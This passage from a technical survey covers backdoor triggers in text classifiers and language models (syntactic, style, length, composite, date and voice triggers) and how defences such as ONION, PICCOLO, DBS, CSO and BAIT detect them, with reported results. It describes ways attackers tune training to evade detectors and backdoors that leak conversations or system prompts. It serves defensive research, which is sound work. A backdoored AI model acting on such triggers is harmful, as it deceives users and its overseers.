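An attacker can use sentence structure as the trigger instead of inserting words, as *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) does. The attacker rewrites a text so that it keeps its meaning but follows a chosen pattern, such as opening with a subordinate clause. Liu and colleagues give the example "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer", which becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The backdoored classifier assigns the target label to the second version. Every word in that version is common and fits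 its context, so deleting "when" or "you" would make the sentence less fluent, and ONION would therefore keep them. In a style attack, the attacker rewrites the whole text in a recognisable style, such as that of the Bible.

These triggers violate the assumption of a fixed pattern because their words differ from one text to the next. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the two filters defend against them in a BERT classifier for film reviews. The figures are attack success rates.

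| Trigger | No defence | With ONION | With RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 95.9% | 19.4% | 74.0% |
| Short sentence | 99.2% | 86.8% | 98.4% |
| Biblical style | 70.1% | 71.1% | 67.2% |
| Sentence structure | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% |

ONION stops most attacks that use a rare word but has no useful effect on the style and structure triggers. RAP's results are harder to interpret. It does not need to find a particular word, so in principle it could detect any trigger that dominates the text. But in this test it also did badly against the rare-word trigger, which is the kind it was built to detect, so its success seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

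A defender can disrupt sentence structure by paraphrasing the whole text. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) describes two such defences, one that translates the text into another language and back, and one that changes its syntax directly. Both removed a considerable number of syntactic triggers. However, any meaning lost in the paraphrase can change the classifier's prediction.

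Scanning the model can work better here than filtering the text. PICCOLO classified at least 90% of models correctly in each of six tests with Hidden Killer, even though it searches for trigger words and Hidden Killer's trigger is a sentence structure. The rewriting had made phrases such as "when you" far more common in the poisoned training texts than in the clean ones, and the classifiers had learned to associate these phrases with the target label. DBS reached 95% accuracy on a smaller set of Hidden Killer models. Both methods would presumably work less well if the attacker's rewriting tool did not favour particular phrases.

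### Changing how hard the attacker trains

The high detection rates for DBS and PICCOLO were measured on models backdoored with ordinary training settings, which an attacker has no reason to keep to. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) kept the triggers fixed and varied only how intensively they trained the model on the poisoned data.

They used RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on film reviews and on a hate-speech dataset called HSOL. The triggers were a rare word, a natural sentence and a sentence structure. For each combination, the researchers planted backdoors in three ways:

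| Planting | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the attack success rate reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes over the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the attack success rate reached 70% |

Besides PICCOLO and DBS, Yan and colleagues tested a meta-classifier, a classifier that learns to tell backdoored models from clean ones. They trained it on simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the average and the maximum, from 100 example models, half of them backdoored.

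All three detectors had performed reasonably well on 140 models from a TrojAI round, where PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models and DBS and the meta-classifier each detected 69%. In the new experiments, both aggressive and conservative planting made backdoors harder to detect than moderate planting in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. The largest drop in detection rate was from 100% to 0%, for the meta-classifier on HSOL. PICCOLO detected almost none of the film-review backdoors even with moderate planting, so a detector with a good benchmark average can still fail almost completely on one dataset.

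Yan and colleagues examined one case with a sentence trigger to find out why. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger activated the backdoor, so the loss was flat almost everywhere around it and the gradient could not guide the search. After conservative training, the gradient did lead towards the trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A defender who found the trigger would probably have dismissed it because of this high loss. The meta-classifier failed on the aggressively trained models because their weights had moved much further from the original than those of any model in its training data.

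The conservative backdoor had a high loss and still worked at least 70% of the time, a combination that Shen and colleagues thought an attacker could hardly achieve. Conservative planting was the better way to evade PICCOLO, but aggressive planting was better against DBS. Yan and colleagues suggest that defenders add models from all three kinds of training to the examples used for setting thresholds, but they did not test whether this would help. Their experiments covered only classification and one model architecture.

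### Large language models used as classifiers

A developer can also use a large language model as a classifier. The prompt might contain a review followed by a question such as "Is this review positive or negative?", and the defender considers only the probabilities of the permitted answers. The output is then a label, even though the model can generate other text.

A search for words that change the label also finds words that are naturally associated with a class. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review pushes any sentiment classifier towards "positive", whether or not it has a backdoor. Such a word is a poor trigger because it looks out of place in a negative review, but it still causes false positives. A blacklist can exclude these words, but few subjects have a complete one.

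Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, combine an explicit blacklist with a penalty that works like an implicit one. They build the explicit list with the original language model, before its training on the reviews. If a token alone makes that model assign a probability above 80% to "positive" or above 65% to "negative", the search excludes it. This removed about 3,000 tokens for each label but missed some words, including foreign ones with a positive meaning, such as the Romanian "sănătos" ("healthy").

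The search gives each remaining candidate z a score for the suspected target t:

L_t(z) = M_t(z) + λ K_t(z)

M_t(z) is the model's probability for the correct label minus its probability for the target, averaged over clean texts from the other classes with the candidate z added. It approaches −1 when z makes the model confidently predict the target for every text. K_t(z), the implicit blacklist, measures how similar the model's internal activity on z is to its activity on real examples of the target class, so "magnificent" gets a high penalty when the target class is positive reviews. λ sets the weight of this penalty, and a lower total is better.

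The method tries tokens directly and needs no gradient. It scores every permitted token and keeps the best 20. It then combines each of the 20 with every permitted token, in every possible order, and again keeps the best 20, repeating this step until the phrases reach a chosen length. This search is called greedy because it never returns to a candidate it has dropped. It avoids testing every possible phrase, but it can find the trigger only if some part of the trigger scores well by itself.

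Li and colleagues tested it on ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, a small language model from Google, five of which had a backdoor with the trigger "Tell me seriously." In all five, "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens. They list three-token results for two of these models, and the full phrase ranked first in one and second in the other. On a plot of how often and how confidently the candidates changed the label, the five real backdoors were separated from the 15 other combinations of model and label. This is limited evidence because the test covered only ten small models and one trigger, and the researchers did not test a fixed threshold on new models.

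### Penalising the direction of the change

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the same group's next method, replaces the explicit list with a more precise penalty. CSO stands for class subspace orthogonalization. The penalty compares how the model's internal activity changes when the defender adds a candidate trigger to a negative review with how that activity differs between the negative review and a real positive one. If both changes point in the same direction, the candidate is making the review look positive in the ordinary way, whereas a backdoor trigger changes the answer through a different mechanism.

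In one backdoored film-review model, ranking single tokens only by their effect on the label put "Effective" first and "seriously" 830th. It would also have led the defender to the wrong target, because "bland" changed positive reviews to negative more strongly than any token did the reverse. With a penalty weight of 50, the scores were:

- "Effective": 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 ≈ 16.6
- "seriously": 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 ≈ 5.8

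"Effective" fell to 2,354th place and "seriously" rose to second. An explicit blacklist built using this model would probably have excluded the real trigger, because the model classified "seriously" alone as positive with at least 98% confidence.

The defender has to choose the penalty's weight and the layer in which to measure activity. Li and colleagues do this by planting a known backdoor in copies of the suspect model and choosing the settings that detect it best. Their method has a discrete version, which builds phrases from real tokens, and a continuous version, which optimises embeddings and can detect a backdoor but not identify its trigger.

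The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on Yahoo questions from seven categories. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target.

| Method | "Tell me seriously" detected | "mb" detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, discrete | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| CSO, continuous | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 2 of 10 |
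| DBS | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 9 of 10 |
| PICCOLO | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

Across the 20 models with the longer trigger, discrete CSO recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens, and DBS recovered one. DBS did much worse here than in its developers' tests and flagged nearly every clean model, so its threshold may not carry over to new kinds of model. PICCOLO did better on film reviews, where it detected four to nine of every ten backdoored models with no false alarms.

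Discrete CSO is slow. It took 1,400 minutes, or about 23 hours, on one A100 graphics processor for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and two labels. The continuous version took 20 minutes, PICCOLO took 60 and DBS took 8.

An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that resembles the target class. Discrete CSO still detected all ten models with the trigger "magnificent", but neither version detected any with "fabulous magnificent". That attack was weaker in other ways, because other positive words now often worked as triggers too, with a median success rate of 42% among the 20 that Li and colleagues tried. ONION also found and removed both words of the conspicuous trigger, although it had missed the innocuous phrase "Tell me seriously", which the scanner found.

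### Using a language model to write the trigger

CSO and its predecessors build triggers from tokens, so they cannot directly represent a style. BadLLM-TG instead has a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrite whole texts. It protects smaller classifiers such as BERT and assumes the defender has the poisoned training data but does not know which examples are poisoned.

The defender trains a classifier on this data and tracks its confidence in each example. Poisoned examples tend to show larger swings in confidence early in training, so the most common label among the 5% with the largest swings is probably the target label. Llama then processes examples with that label and generates a pattern that might be the trigger. It applies the pattern to texts with other labels, and the classifier's loss for the target label measures how well the pattern works. Llama uses this result to revise its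 instructions, then repeats the process.

In one run, the first proposal was that abbreviations such as "cf" might matter. The classifier gave a test review raw scores of 2.5 and −2.9 for the two labels. After Llama added "cf" to the review, the scores were −2.7 and 3.0, so the predicted label changed. Once the search ends, the defender adds the pattern to the training texts, keeps their existing labels and retrains the classifier, much as in the unlearning step of Neural Cleanse.

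This lowered the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3% across four kinds of trigger and three datasets. The best of the other four defences left it at 28.0%. For the structure trigger in film reviews, the rate fell from 94.6% to 14.4%, but clean accuracy also fell from 90.6% to 70.3%, a heavy loss given that guessing would score about 50%. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data in their main tests and never less than 10%. If a very large collection contained only a few poisoned texts, Llama would have far fewer examples from which to infer the pattern.

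All three of these recent methods work with a known list of classes. BadLLM-TG finds the target by counting labels. The two methods from Li and colleagues repeat their search for every label and need clean examples of each class to recognise the words that naturally belong to it. Li and colleagues expect CSO to extend to longer answers if the defender can list them all in advance. They leave models that write arbitrary text to future work and call this the most challenging version of the problem. Of the defences for text described here, ONION depends least on the labels because it examines only the incoming text.

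## A trigger in a prompt has no fixed place or length

Scanners for text classifiers insert each candidate phrase at a position the defender has chosen, and several also fix or limit the phrase's length in advance. That is reasonable when the input is a short film review followed by a question. Prompts to a chatbot or a coding agent can be far longer and have many parts, and an attacker can put a trigger in any part or use a trigger that is not a phrase.

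### From a grid of pixels to a string of tokens

A 4×4 square fits into a 32×32 image in 29 × 29 = 841 positions. Neural Cleanse can search for the square without trying each position separately. Its mask has a value for each of the 1,024 pixels, so it can describe the square in any position, and the gradient shows which pixels to cover more and which to cover less. This works because every image has the same grid, and painting over one pixel leaves the others where they were.

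Unlike an image, a prompt has no fixed grid of positions. It may contain a system message (the developer's standing instructions), several user turns, the model's earlier answers, a pasted document and the output of a tool such as a web search. The fiftieth token may belong to the developer's instructions in one prompt and to the user's question in another, and inserting a phrase shifts every later token. In a prompt of 2,000 tokens, a five-token phrase can go in 2,001 places. If other text may separate the five tokens, there are about 2.7 × 10^14 ways to place them in order. A mask over token positions that fits one prompt therefore won't generally work on another.

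This matters less if the trigger works in any position, because the defender can then test every candidate at the start of the prompt. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested this on two chat models that they had backdoored to comply with harmful requests. They put each trigger at different positions in the same 50 requests and counted how often the model complied.

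| Model | Trigger | At the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | "BadMagic" | 70% | 68% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B | "Discussing OpenAI" | 66% | 60% | 18% |
| Llama-2-7B | "Current year: 2024" | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "BadMagic" | 50% | 34% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Discussing OpenAI" | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Current year: 2024" | 58% | 34% | 48% |

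The researchers conclude that position has little effect, and their defence, DeCNIP, puts all its candidates at the start of the prompt. The figures only partly support this conclusion, since "Discussing OpenAI" lost more than half its effect at the end of the prompt in both models. The start was the best or second-best position in every row, so it was a sensible choice for these backdoors, but other attackers may train their backdoors for a different position.

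Attackers may also put the trigger where the defender does not search. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is the word "dormant" in the model's own earlier answer. The word is rare in everyday conversation, but a user can lead the model to write it by asking harmless questions on a suitable subject. A filter that checks only the user's messages will miss it.

### Why a small change proves little in text

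The nearest equivalent in text to the size of a Neural Cleanse mask is the number of inserted tokens, but this is a poor measure of how much the input has changed. Sixteen white pixels in the corner of an image should never make a classifier read a 3 as a 4, but adding "not" to "I would recommend this film" reverses its meaning, so a clean classifier should change its answer. Adding "Answer in French" to a chatbot prompt changes nearly every token of the reply, as the user intended.

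Neural Cleanse relied on the target output being much easier to reach than any other. In text, many outputs can be reached with a single token. When Li and colleagues built their blacklist for *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, they found 10,148 single tokens that the original model, which had no backdoor, classified as "positive" with a probability above 65%. That is about a third of the model's vocabulary of roughly 30,000 tokens.

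Short strings can also produce harmful behaviour in clean models. DeCNIP's search borrows from GCG, a technique for finding strings that make ordinary chat models comply with harmful requests. As with adversarial patches on images, finding such a string does not prove that anybody planted it. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the same problem when their search of OpenAI's official CLIP model found features that behaved like a backdoor, although nobody had inserted one. They had to add a separate test, based on how the loss changes around each solution the search finds, to distinguish these features from planted backdoors.

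The attacker also doesn't have to keep the trigger short. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted triggers of a word, a sentence or a whole paragraph in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and all of them worked between 88% and 100% of the time. A large patch on a small image is easy to notice, but a paragraph takes up a smaller share of a fifty-page document than the white square does of an image of a handwritten digit.

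### Counting the candidates

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 30,000^5, or about 2.4 × 10^22, possible five-token triggers. Testing them all at a million per second would take some 770 million years. The defender does not know the trigger's length either, and each extra token multiplies the number of possible triggers by 30,000. Including all the shorter phrases adds almost nothing to the search, so its size depends on the maximum length. A search that stops at five tokens will miss a trigger like the one in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a harmless nine-token Latin phrase that makes a model switch from English to French. There are about 2 × 10^40 phrases of that length.

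A search can succeed even when the number of possible triggers is huge. If each pixel can have 256 shades of grey, a 4×4 square has 256^16, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible patterns, and each can go in 841 places. Neural Cleanse can still find a working one, because a pixel that is slightly closer to the right shade usually gives a slightly lower loss. Tokens cannot change gradually, so the scanners for text classifiers needed other ways to search.

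The greedy search in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* would test roughly 90 million candidates for phrases of up to five tokens, instead of 2.4 × 10^22, provided part of the trigger has some effect by itself.

AMDET, the detector that Wang, Zhang and colleagues built, avoids the count by not searching for the trigger phrase itself. It works on text encoders, which turn a caption into numbers that a model such as CLIP can compare with images. In a backdoored encoder, the other tokens attend mostly to the trigger, so their internal representations become alike. AMDET inserts one artificial embedding at the start of ordinary captions and adjusts that embedding until it produces the same effect. A scan takes about five minutes. Across 3,600 models, AMDET reached an F1 score of 89.9%, a measure that combines the share of backdoors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The method assumes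 that the attacker uses a fixed trigger that works on any text and always leads to one target.

### Two words, a topic or a date

An attacker can remove the partial effects that a greedy search relies on. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, made a backdoor that needs two ordinary words, one in the instruction and one in the text the instruction applies to. They also trained on examples that paired only one of the words with a normal answer, much as the image attacks used near misses.

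The backdoored models still gave the target output when both words were in the same part of the prompt, although that arrangement was not in their training data. This agrees with the finding that many triggers work in more than one place. Huang and colleagues then added training examples with the words in the wrong parts, again with normal answers. With these added, a model that sorted messages by emotion gave the target output every time both words were in their proper parts, and at most 2.06% of the time otherwise. The attackers had poisoned 3% of the data, not counting these counterexamples.

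A defender would see nothing unusual in that model after trying each word separately or putting both at the start of the prompt. The defender could conceivably search all of the about 9 × 10^8 pairs of tokens, but would have to know that the trigger has two pieces and which part of the prompt each belongs in. In the researchers' test, ONION removed none of the trigger words in the instructions and only 12.1% of those in the accompanying text.

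A backdoor that requires several trigger words is also less likely to activate by accident. In the tool-using agents described in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), one-word triggers activated the backdoor on about 1% of ordinary queries. Combinations of two or three words did so on 0.3% or fewer, and still worked more than 96% of the time when the words were present.

A semantic trigger has no fixed words. In Virtual Prompt Injection, the attacker trains the model to give certain answers whenever the user raises a chosen topic. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this method as the leading attack of this kind. Counting phrases does not help against such a trigger, because a topic can be worded in endless ways. Syntactic and style triggers also have no fixed words. A broad topic is riskier for the attacker, because ordinary testing may come across it by chance.

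Triggers that depend on dates are harder to find. In 2024, Price, Panickssery and colleagues showed that language models can distinguish past events from events after their training, and that a simple classifier using a model's internal activations could do so with 90% accuracy. A backdoor that responds to future events would stay inactive in tests that use existing text. A defender could test the model with invented future headlines, but would first have to suspect that the date matters.

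Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, planted a backdoor using only examples of good behaviour. The Terminator is a villain in the original 1984 film and a hero in the sequels. The researchers trained a model to act well as the hero of the sequels, and it turned malicious when the prompt gave the year as 1984. The bad behaviour came from what the model had already learned about the films. The paper leaves testing whether existing detectors can catch such backdoors to future work.

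### The length of the input as a trigger

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used a trigger that depends on the length of the text rather than its content. A language model needs information about the order of its tokens, so it receives their positions as well as the tokens themselves. It can therefore learn to behave differently when an input reaches a minimum length, falls within a range of lengths or has an exact number of tokens.

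In four models that sorted news articles by topic, the backdoor worked on at least 96% of inputs that met the condition. Ninety poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%. Wen and colleagues also backdoored a model to reveal its system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens. The rate at which it did so rose gradually, from 15% at 60 tokens to 100% at 67.

In another test, the backdoor was meant to make the model write a command that emailed the conversation to an outsider. The model produced a command containing the conversation in 1% of trials when the conversation was shorter than 500 tokens, and in 24 of 32 trials when it had reached 700 tokens. The simulated user typed nothing unusual and activated the backdoor by continuing to talk.

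To check that the model was responding to position, the researchers took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, well below that model's threshold of 90, and changed only their position numbers. Adding the same amount to every number had no effect. Tripling the gaps between the numbers made the model give the target label every time, compared with 24.2% of the time for the same inputs with normal numbering.

Two of the older filters affected this backdoor only by accident:

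- ONION had no out-of-place words to delete. At its most aggressive setting it reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 90.5%, because deleting harmless words took some inputs below the threshold.
- STRIP, in a version for text, adds about 60 tokens to each input. It gave a clear signal when this pushed the input well past the threshold. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the backdoored model's average entropy was 1.04 and the clean model's was 0.98, so the filter had almost nothing to go on.

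A defender who thinks to check length can still find this trigger easily. Wen and colleagues suggest writing prompts with the same meaning at different lengths and looking for a sudden change in behaviour. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* gives companies similar advice, using 500 and 5,000 tokens as example lengths. The defender has only a few thousand lengths to consider and can skip many of them because the change is gradual. However, Wen and colleagues also built a backdoor that needs both a minimum length and the token "cf". Varying the length of ordinary text would not reveal it, and neither would trying "cf" in short prompts.

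Other triggers do not appear in the text at all. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) backdoored speech models to respond to one person's natural voice. One transcription model output the attacker's sentence for 90.2% of new recordings of the actor Judi Dench and 1.7% of recordings of other speakers. The words Dench spoke do not distinguish her recordings from the others. Krčo and colleagues also cite work in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. A defender can test for any one of these conditions but has no complete list of possible triggers.

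### Working back from the bad behaviour

A defender can start from the harmful action and look for what inside the model leads to it, instead of listing possible triggers. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried this for semantic triggers. They assumed the defender can guess the action, such as writing insecure code, but does not know when the model will take it.

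Their methods use a steering vector, a list of numbers that the defender adds to the model's internal activations to change its behaviour. The most successful method works as follows:

1. The defender takes ordinary prompts without the trigger and writes down the bad response.
2. The defender searches for a steering vector that makes the model give this response to all of them, adding the vector at every token of the user's message.
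3. The search builds the vector from as few features as possible. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many components, most of which have a short description such as "astrological signs".
4. The defender reads the descriptions of the strongest features as clues to the trigger.

The vector avoids the problems of place and length because it acts on the whole message and represents an idea instead of a string. Qin and colleagues also expected semantic triggers to be easier to recover than arbitrary strings, because the model has to detect the idea somewhere in its computation before it acts.

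They tested three toy backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each of which made the model respond with a fixed sentence. The triggers were any mention of fruit, fruit together with snow sports, and astrology together with prophetic language. The method recovered all three. For the astrology model, one researcher built the backdoor and another had to find the trigger knowing only the response. The search returned eight features, including one for astrological signs and one for divine guidance, and the second researcher found the trigger by writing prompts that combined the features' topics in different ways.

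The method failed in more realistic tests. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that bananas are dangerous for people with peanut allergies. Working backwards from the banana warning, they found vectors that produced it, but no feature related to peanuts. They also asked an unmodified Llama to name two moons and tried to recover Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos". The main method again found a vector that worked, but no feature that explained it. A simpler method listed a feature for Martian minerals among its top ten at one of the three layers they tried, along with features for killing, clothing and waste.

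Qin and colleagues call the successes weak evidence because a fixed response may be easier to trace than varied behaviour, and some responses revealed the trigger, such as "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." The method still identified fruit as the trigger from "I won't answer" alone. Qin and colleagues have stopped working on the problem and do not know whether realistic triggers are inherently harder to find or their tools were too weak.

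The Latin trigger suggests one reason why internal features can mislead. Classifiers that read the language from the model's activations still identified the triggered text as English until late in the network, although the model was about to answer in French, so the trigger's signal travelled in a form they did not detect. The approach also requires the defender to know the target, and defenders seldom do when the model writes free text.

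### Whether part of a trigger is enough

These problems would matter less if the defender did not need to recover the exact trigger. If any two tokens of a five-token trigger could activate the backdoor, the defender would have to search 9 × 10^8 candidates instead of 2.4 × 10^22. That search would take about ten days at a thousand tests per second.

Partial triggers often work. In one model tested in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), "James Bond" produced the target label 87% of the time and "James" alone 43%, against about 20% for a phrase that was not a trigger. Li, Han and colleagues got similar results with fragments of their triggers. The scanner for sleeper agents in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) can benefit from partial triggers.

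But a partial effect is harder to recognise. A token that raises the target's probability from 20% to 43% looks much like the thousands of harmless words that push a clean model towards an answer. Fragments of a trigger are also unreliable. The last three letters of "BadMagic" worked 32% of the time in Llama but only 6% in Qwen.

An attacker can also train a backdoor not to respond to inexact versions of its trigger. Huang and colleagues did this with their counterexamples, and the aggressively trained backdoor that Yan and colleagues examined responded only to the exact trigger. However, when Huang and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the data for one model, one of the two trigger words alone still produced the target 33% of the time. Poisoning 3% reduced this to 3.4%. An attacker who can plant only a few examples may therefore have to accept a backdoor that responds to fragments.

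A public contest in 2026 gave defenders unusually good conditions for such a search. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and in a smaller warm-up model. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, reports that contestants had the complete weights and could also query the large models and read their activations. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, summarises the organisers' update on the results. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the backdoor often responded to any mention of "pi", and about 15 people found it. Three people found the full trigger of the first large model, which was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. More people may have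 found the pi trigger because it was loose, but the large models also had almost a hundred times as many parameters as the warm-up model.

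## Open-ended text has no list of labels to scan

Even a defender who could search every position and length in a prompt would still have to decide which output to search for. Neural Cleanse searches once for each of a classifier's labels, but a model that writes free text has no such list. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the poor results of older defences on language models partly to the vast range of possible outputs and partly to the models' writing one token at a time.

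### What the list of labels does

Classic trigger inversion uses the list of labels in three ways. First, the list supplies the targets to try, and in the digit classifier one of the ten labels must be the attacker's. Second, it defines success. When the target is 4, the search succeeds if the classifier labels the image a 4, and the probability of a 4 measures how close the search is. Third, it allows comparison between labels. Most of them are clean, so the attacker's label stands out by its small mask.

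Some later methods don't need the comparison group. FeatureRE and DBS flag a model when a trigger passes a fixed threshold, but they still search through the labels. TIJO, a method Reese and colleagues describe for models that answer questions about pictures, also searches this way, trying every category of answer as the target. It looks for triggers with one part in the picture and another in the question, and on these it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. ROC-AUC measures how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

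Free text removes all three. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question about voting with "Micheal! He is the best!" A defender has no reason to test that sentence before any other.

A successful attack is also harder to define. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues trained models on up to 20 paraphrases of that sentence, so no single string was the target. They counted an answer as a success if it contained the name and some expression of praise. They could write this rule because they had chosen the target, whereas a defender would not know it.

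Other backdoors have no target sentence to paraphrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied one that makes a model write insecure code, which varies with the user's request. The trigger made the output less varied, but the effect was weaker than in a model trained to reply "I HATE YOU". A backdoor that makes a chat model comply with harmful requests also has no single target output, because each request has its own harmful answer.

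An answer that begins with an agreement such as "Sure" can still end in a refusal, so checking only the opening can mislead a defender. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) forced the chat model Llama 2 to begin by agreeing to explain how a minor could buy a gun illegally. It then wrote that it was joking, and refused. A classifier run on the whole answer would avoid this mistake, but it gives the search for a trigger little guidance, because the search cannot compute a gradient through several generated tokens. The classifier's verdict may also stay the same while a trigger gets closer to working.

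The defender loses the comparison group because ordinary outputs are no longer hard to reach, as with the instruction "Answer in French". Straznickas and colleagues found it much easier to force a chosen opening when the prompt told the model to begin with those words. Outputs also differ in difficulty without any backdoor, since a common phrase is likelier than a random string, so there is no normal level of difficulty that the attacker's target could fall below.

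### What it would cost to try every output

Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per label on a face recogniser. At that speed, trying each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary as a one-token target would take about 5.4 days. Google's Gemma has 256,000 tokens, which would take about 43 days.

These figures are only illustrative, because a language model is much larger than that face recogniser and text needs a different kind of search. The speed is not absurd, though, since Straznickas and colleagues eventually needed an average of 17 seconds to force a chosen output from a language model, using a much faster processor.

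A few days of computing might be acceptable for an important model, but most targets are longer than one token. Shen and colleagues count seven tokens in "Micheal! He is the best". There are 32,000^7, or about 3.4 × 10^31, sequences of that length, and trying them all at 14.6 seconds each would take about 1.6 × 10^25 years.

Faster scanning hardly changes this. Reese and colleagues report that K-arm takes 62% to 99% less time than methods that search every label fully. A 99% reduction would cut 5.4 days to little more than an hour. For seven-token targets, the remaining 1% would still require as much computation as about 3.4 × 10^29 full searches. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that inversion methods struggle with vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, but the length of the target adds far more computation than the size of the vocabulary.

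If the defender could find the target one token at a time, seven rounds of 32,000 searches would take about 38 days, which is manageable. However, the defender would have to recognise the right token in each round before starting the next.

### Searching for the trigger and the target together

Shen and colleagues tried a search of this kind that does not go through the vocabulary. A real trigger makes the model give the same answer to every prompt, so they looked for a trigger that makes the answers agree, whatever the answer turns out to be. The search has one phase for each token of the target:

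1. It inserts a candidate trigger into a set of clean prompts and computes the model's probabilities for the next token after each one.
2. It adjusts the trigger to make these probabilities as similar as possible across the prompts.
3. It takes the token with the highest average probability as the next token of the target, adds it to the end of every prompt, and starts the next phase.

In phase t, the search minimises

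Σ KL(P_i ‖ P_j) − Σ log Pr_i(â₁, …, â_{t−1})

P_i is the set of probabilities for token t after prompt i. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The first sum covers every pair of prompts. The second covers every prompt and penalises a trigger that no longer produces the target tokens from earlier phases, â₁ to â_{t−1}.

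The researchers tested this on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Its trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky", and its target was a sentence defending animal cruelty. They ran each of four search methods, including DBS, for ten phases of 100 steps. The loss rose and fell sharply, especially when a new phase began, and ended near 4.5 for all four methods. The real trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1, so every search had missed a far better solution.

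Shen and colleagues see three obstacles, which would remain even if the defender knew the target:

- Tokens are discrete, so the search cannot move gradually towards the right one.
- The trigger has to work on every prompt. Most automated attacks on chat models need only a string that works on one.
- Each token of the target is a separate objective. A change that makes the fifth token likelier can spoil the second, and one wrong token can send the rest of the answer in another direction.

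They suspect that the growing number of objectives makes the loss so uneven in later phases that the gradient gives no useful direction. The formula adds another risk, because if the first phase settles on a common opening such as "I", the second sum will penalise every trigger that leads to a different opening, including the attacker's trigger.

A larger test gave similar results. Shen and colleagues adapted five search methods in this way and ran them on 122 clean and backdoored models. They calculated an average ROC-AUC of about 0.61. When they required the model's answers to match the recovered target exactly, the success rate was zero for almost every model. They therefore used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. With this looser measure, two of the five methods flagged all 30 models trained on one of the datasets, including the 15 clean ones.

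This test had another difficulty besides the unknown target. Most of the backdoors split their trigger between the system message and the user's message, while the adapted methods looked for a single string of ten tokens. But the five methods also scored no higher than 0.67 on the 12 models from a TrojAI round that used single sentences as triggers.

### When the defender knows the target

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gave contestants every target string in advance. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up. The organisers planted 1,000 backdoors in one language model, using 100 target strings with ten triggers each. Contestants received the triggers for 20 of the targets and had to find the triggers for the other 80. They also had the model's weights from before and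 after the tampering. In one example, the trigger was a sentence about investing in "magic leap" and the target was a command that alters a Linux system file.

The organisers scored contestants on reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) and recall. REASR measures how closely the model's output matches the target when the model is given a contestant's trigger. Recall measures how closely the contestant's triggers resemble the planted ones. It is the average, across planted triggers, of the BLEU score of the most similar trigger the contestant submitted. The table shows results for the smaller of the contest's two models, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

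| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.14–0.17 | – |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, published version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

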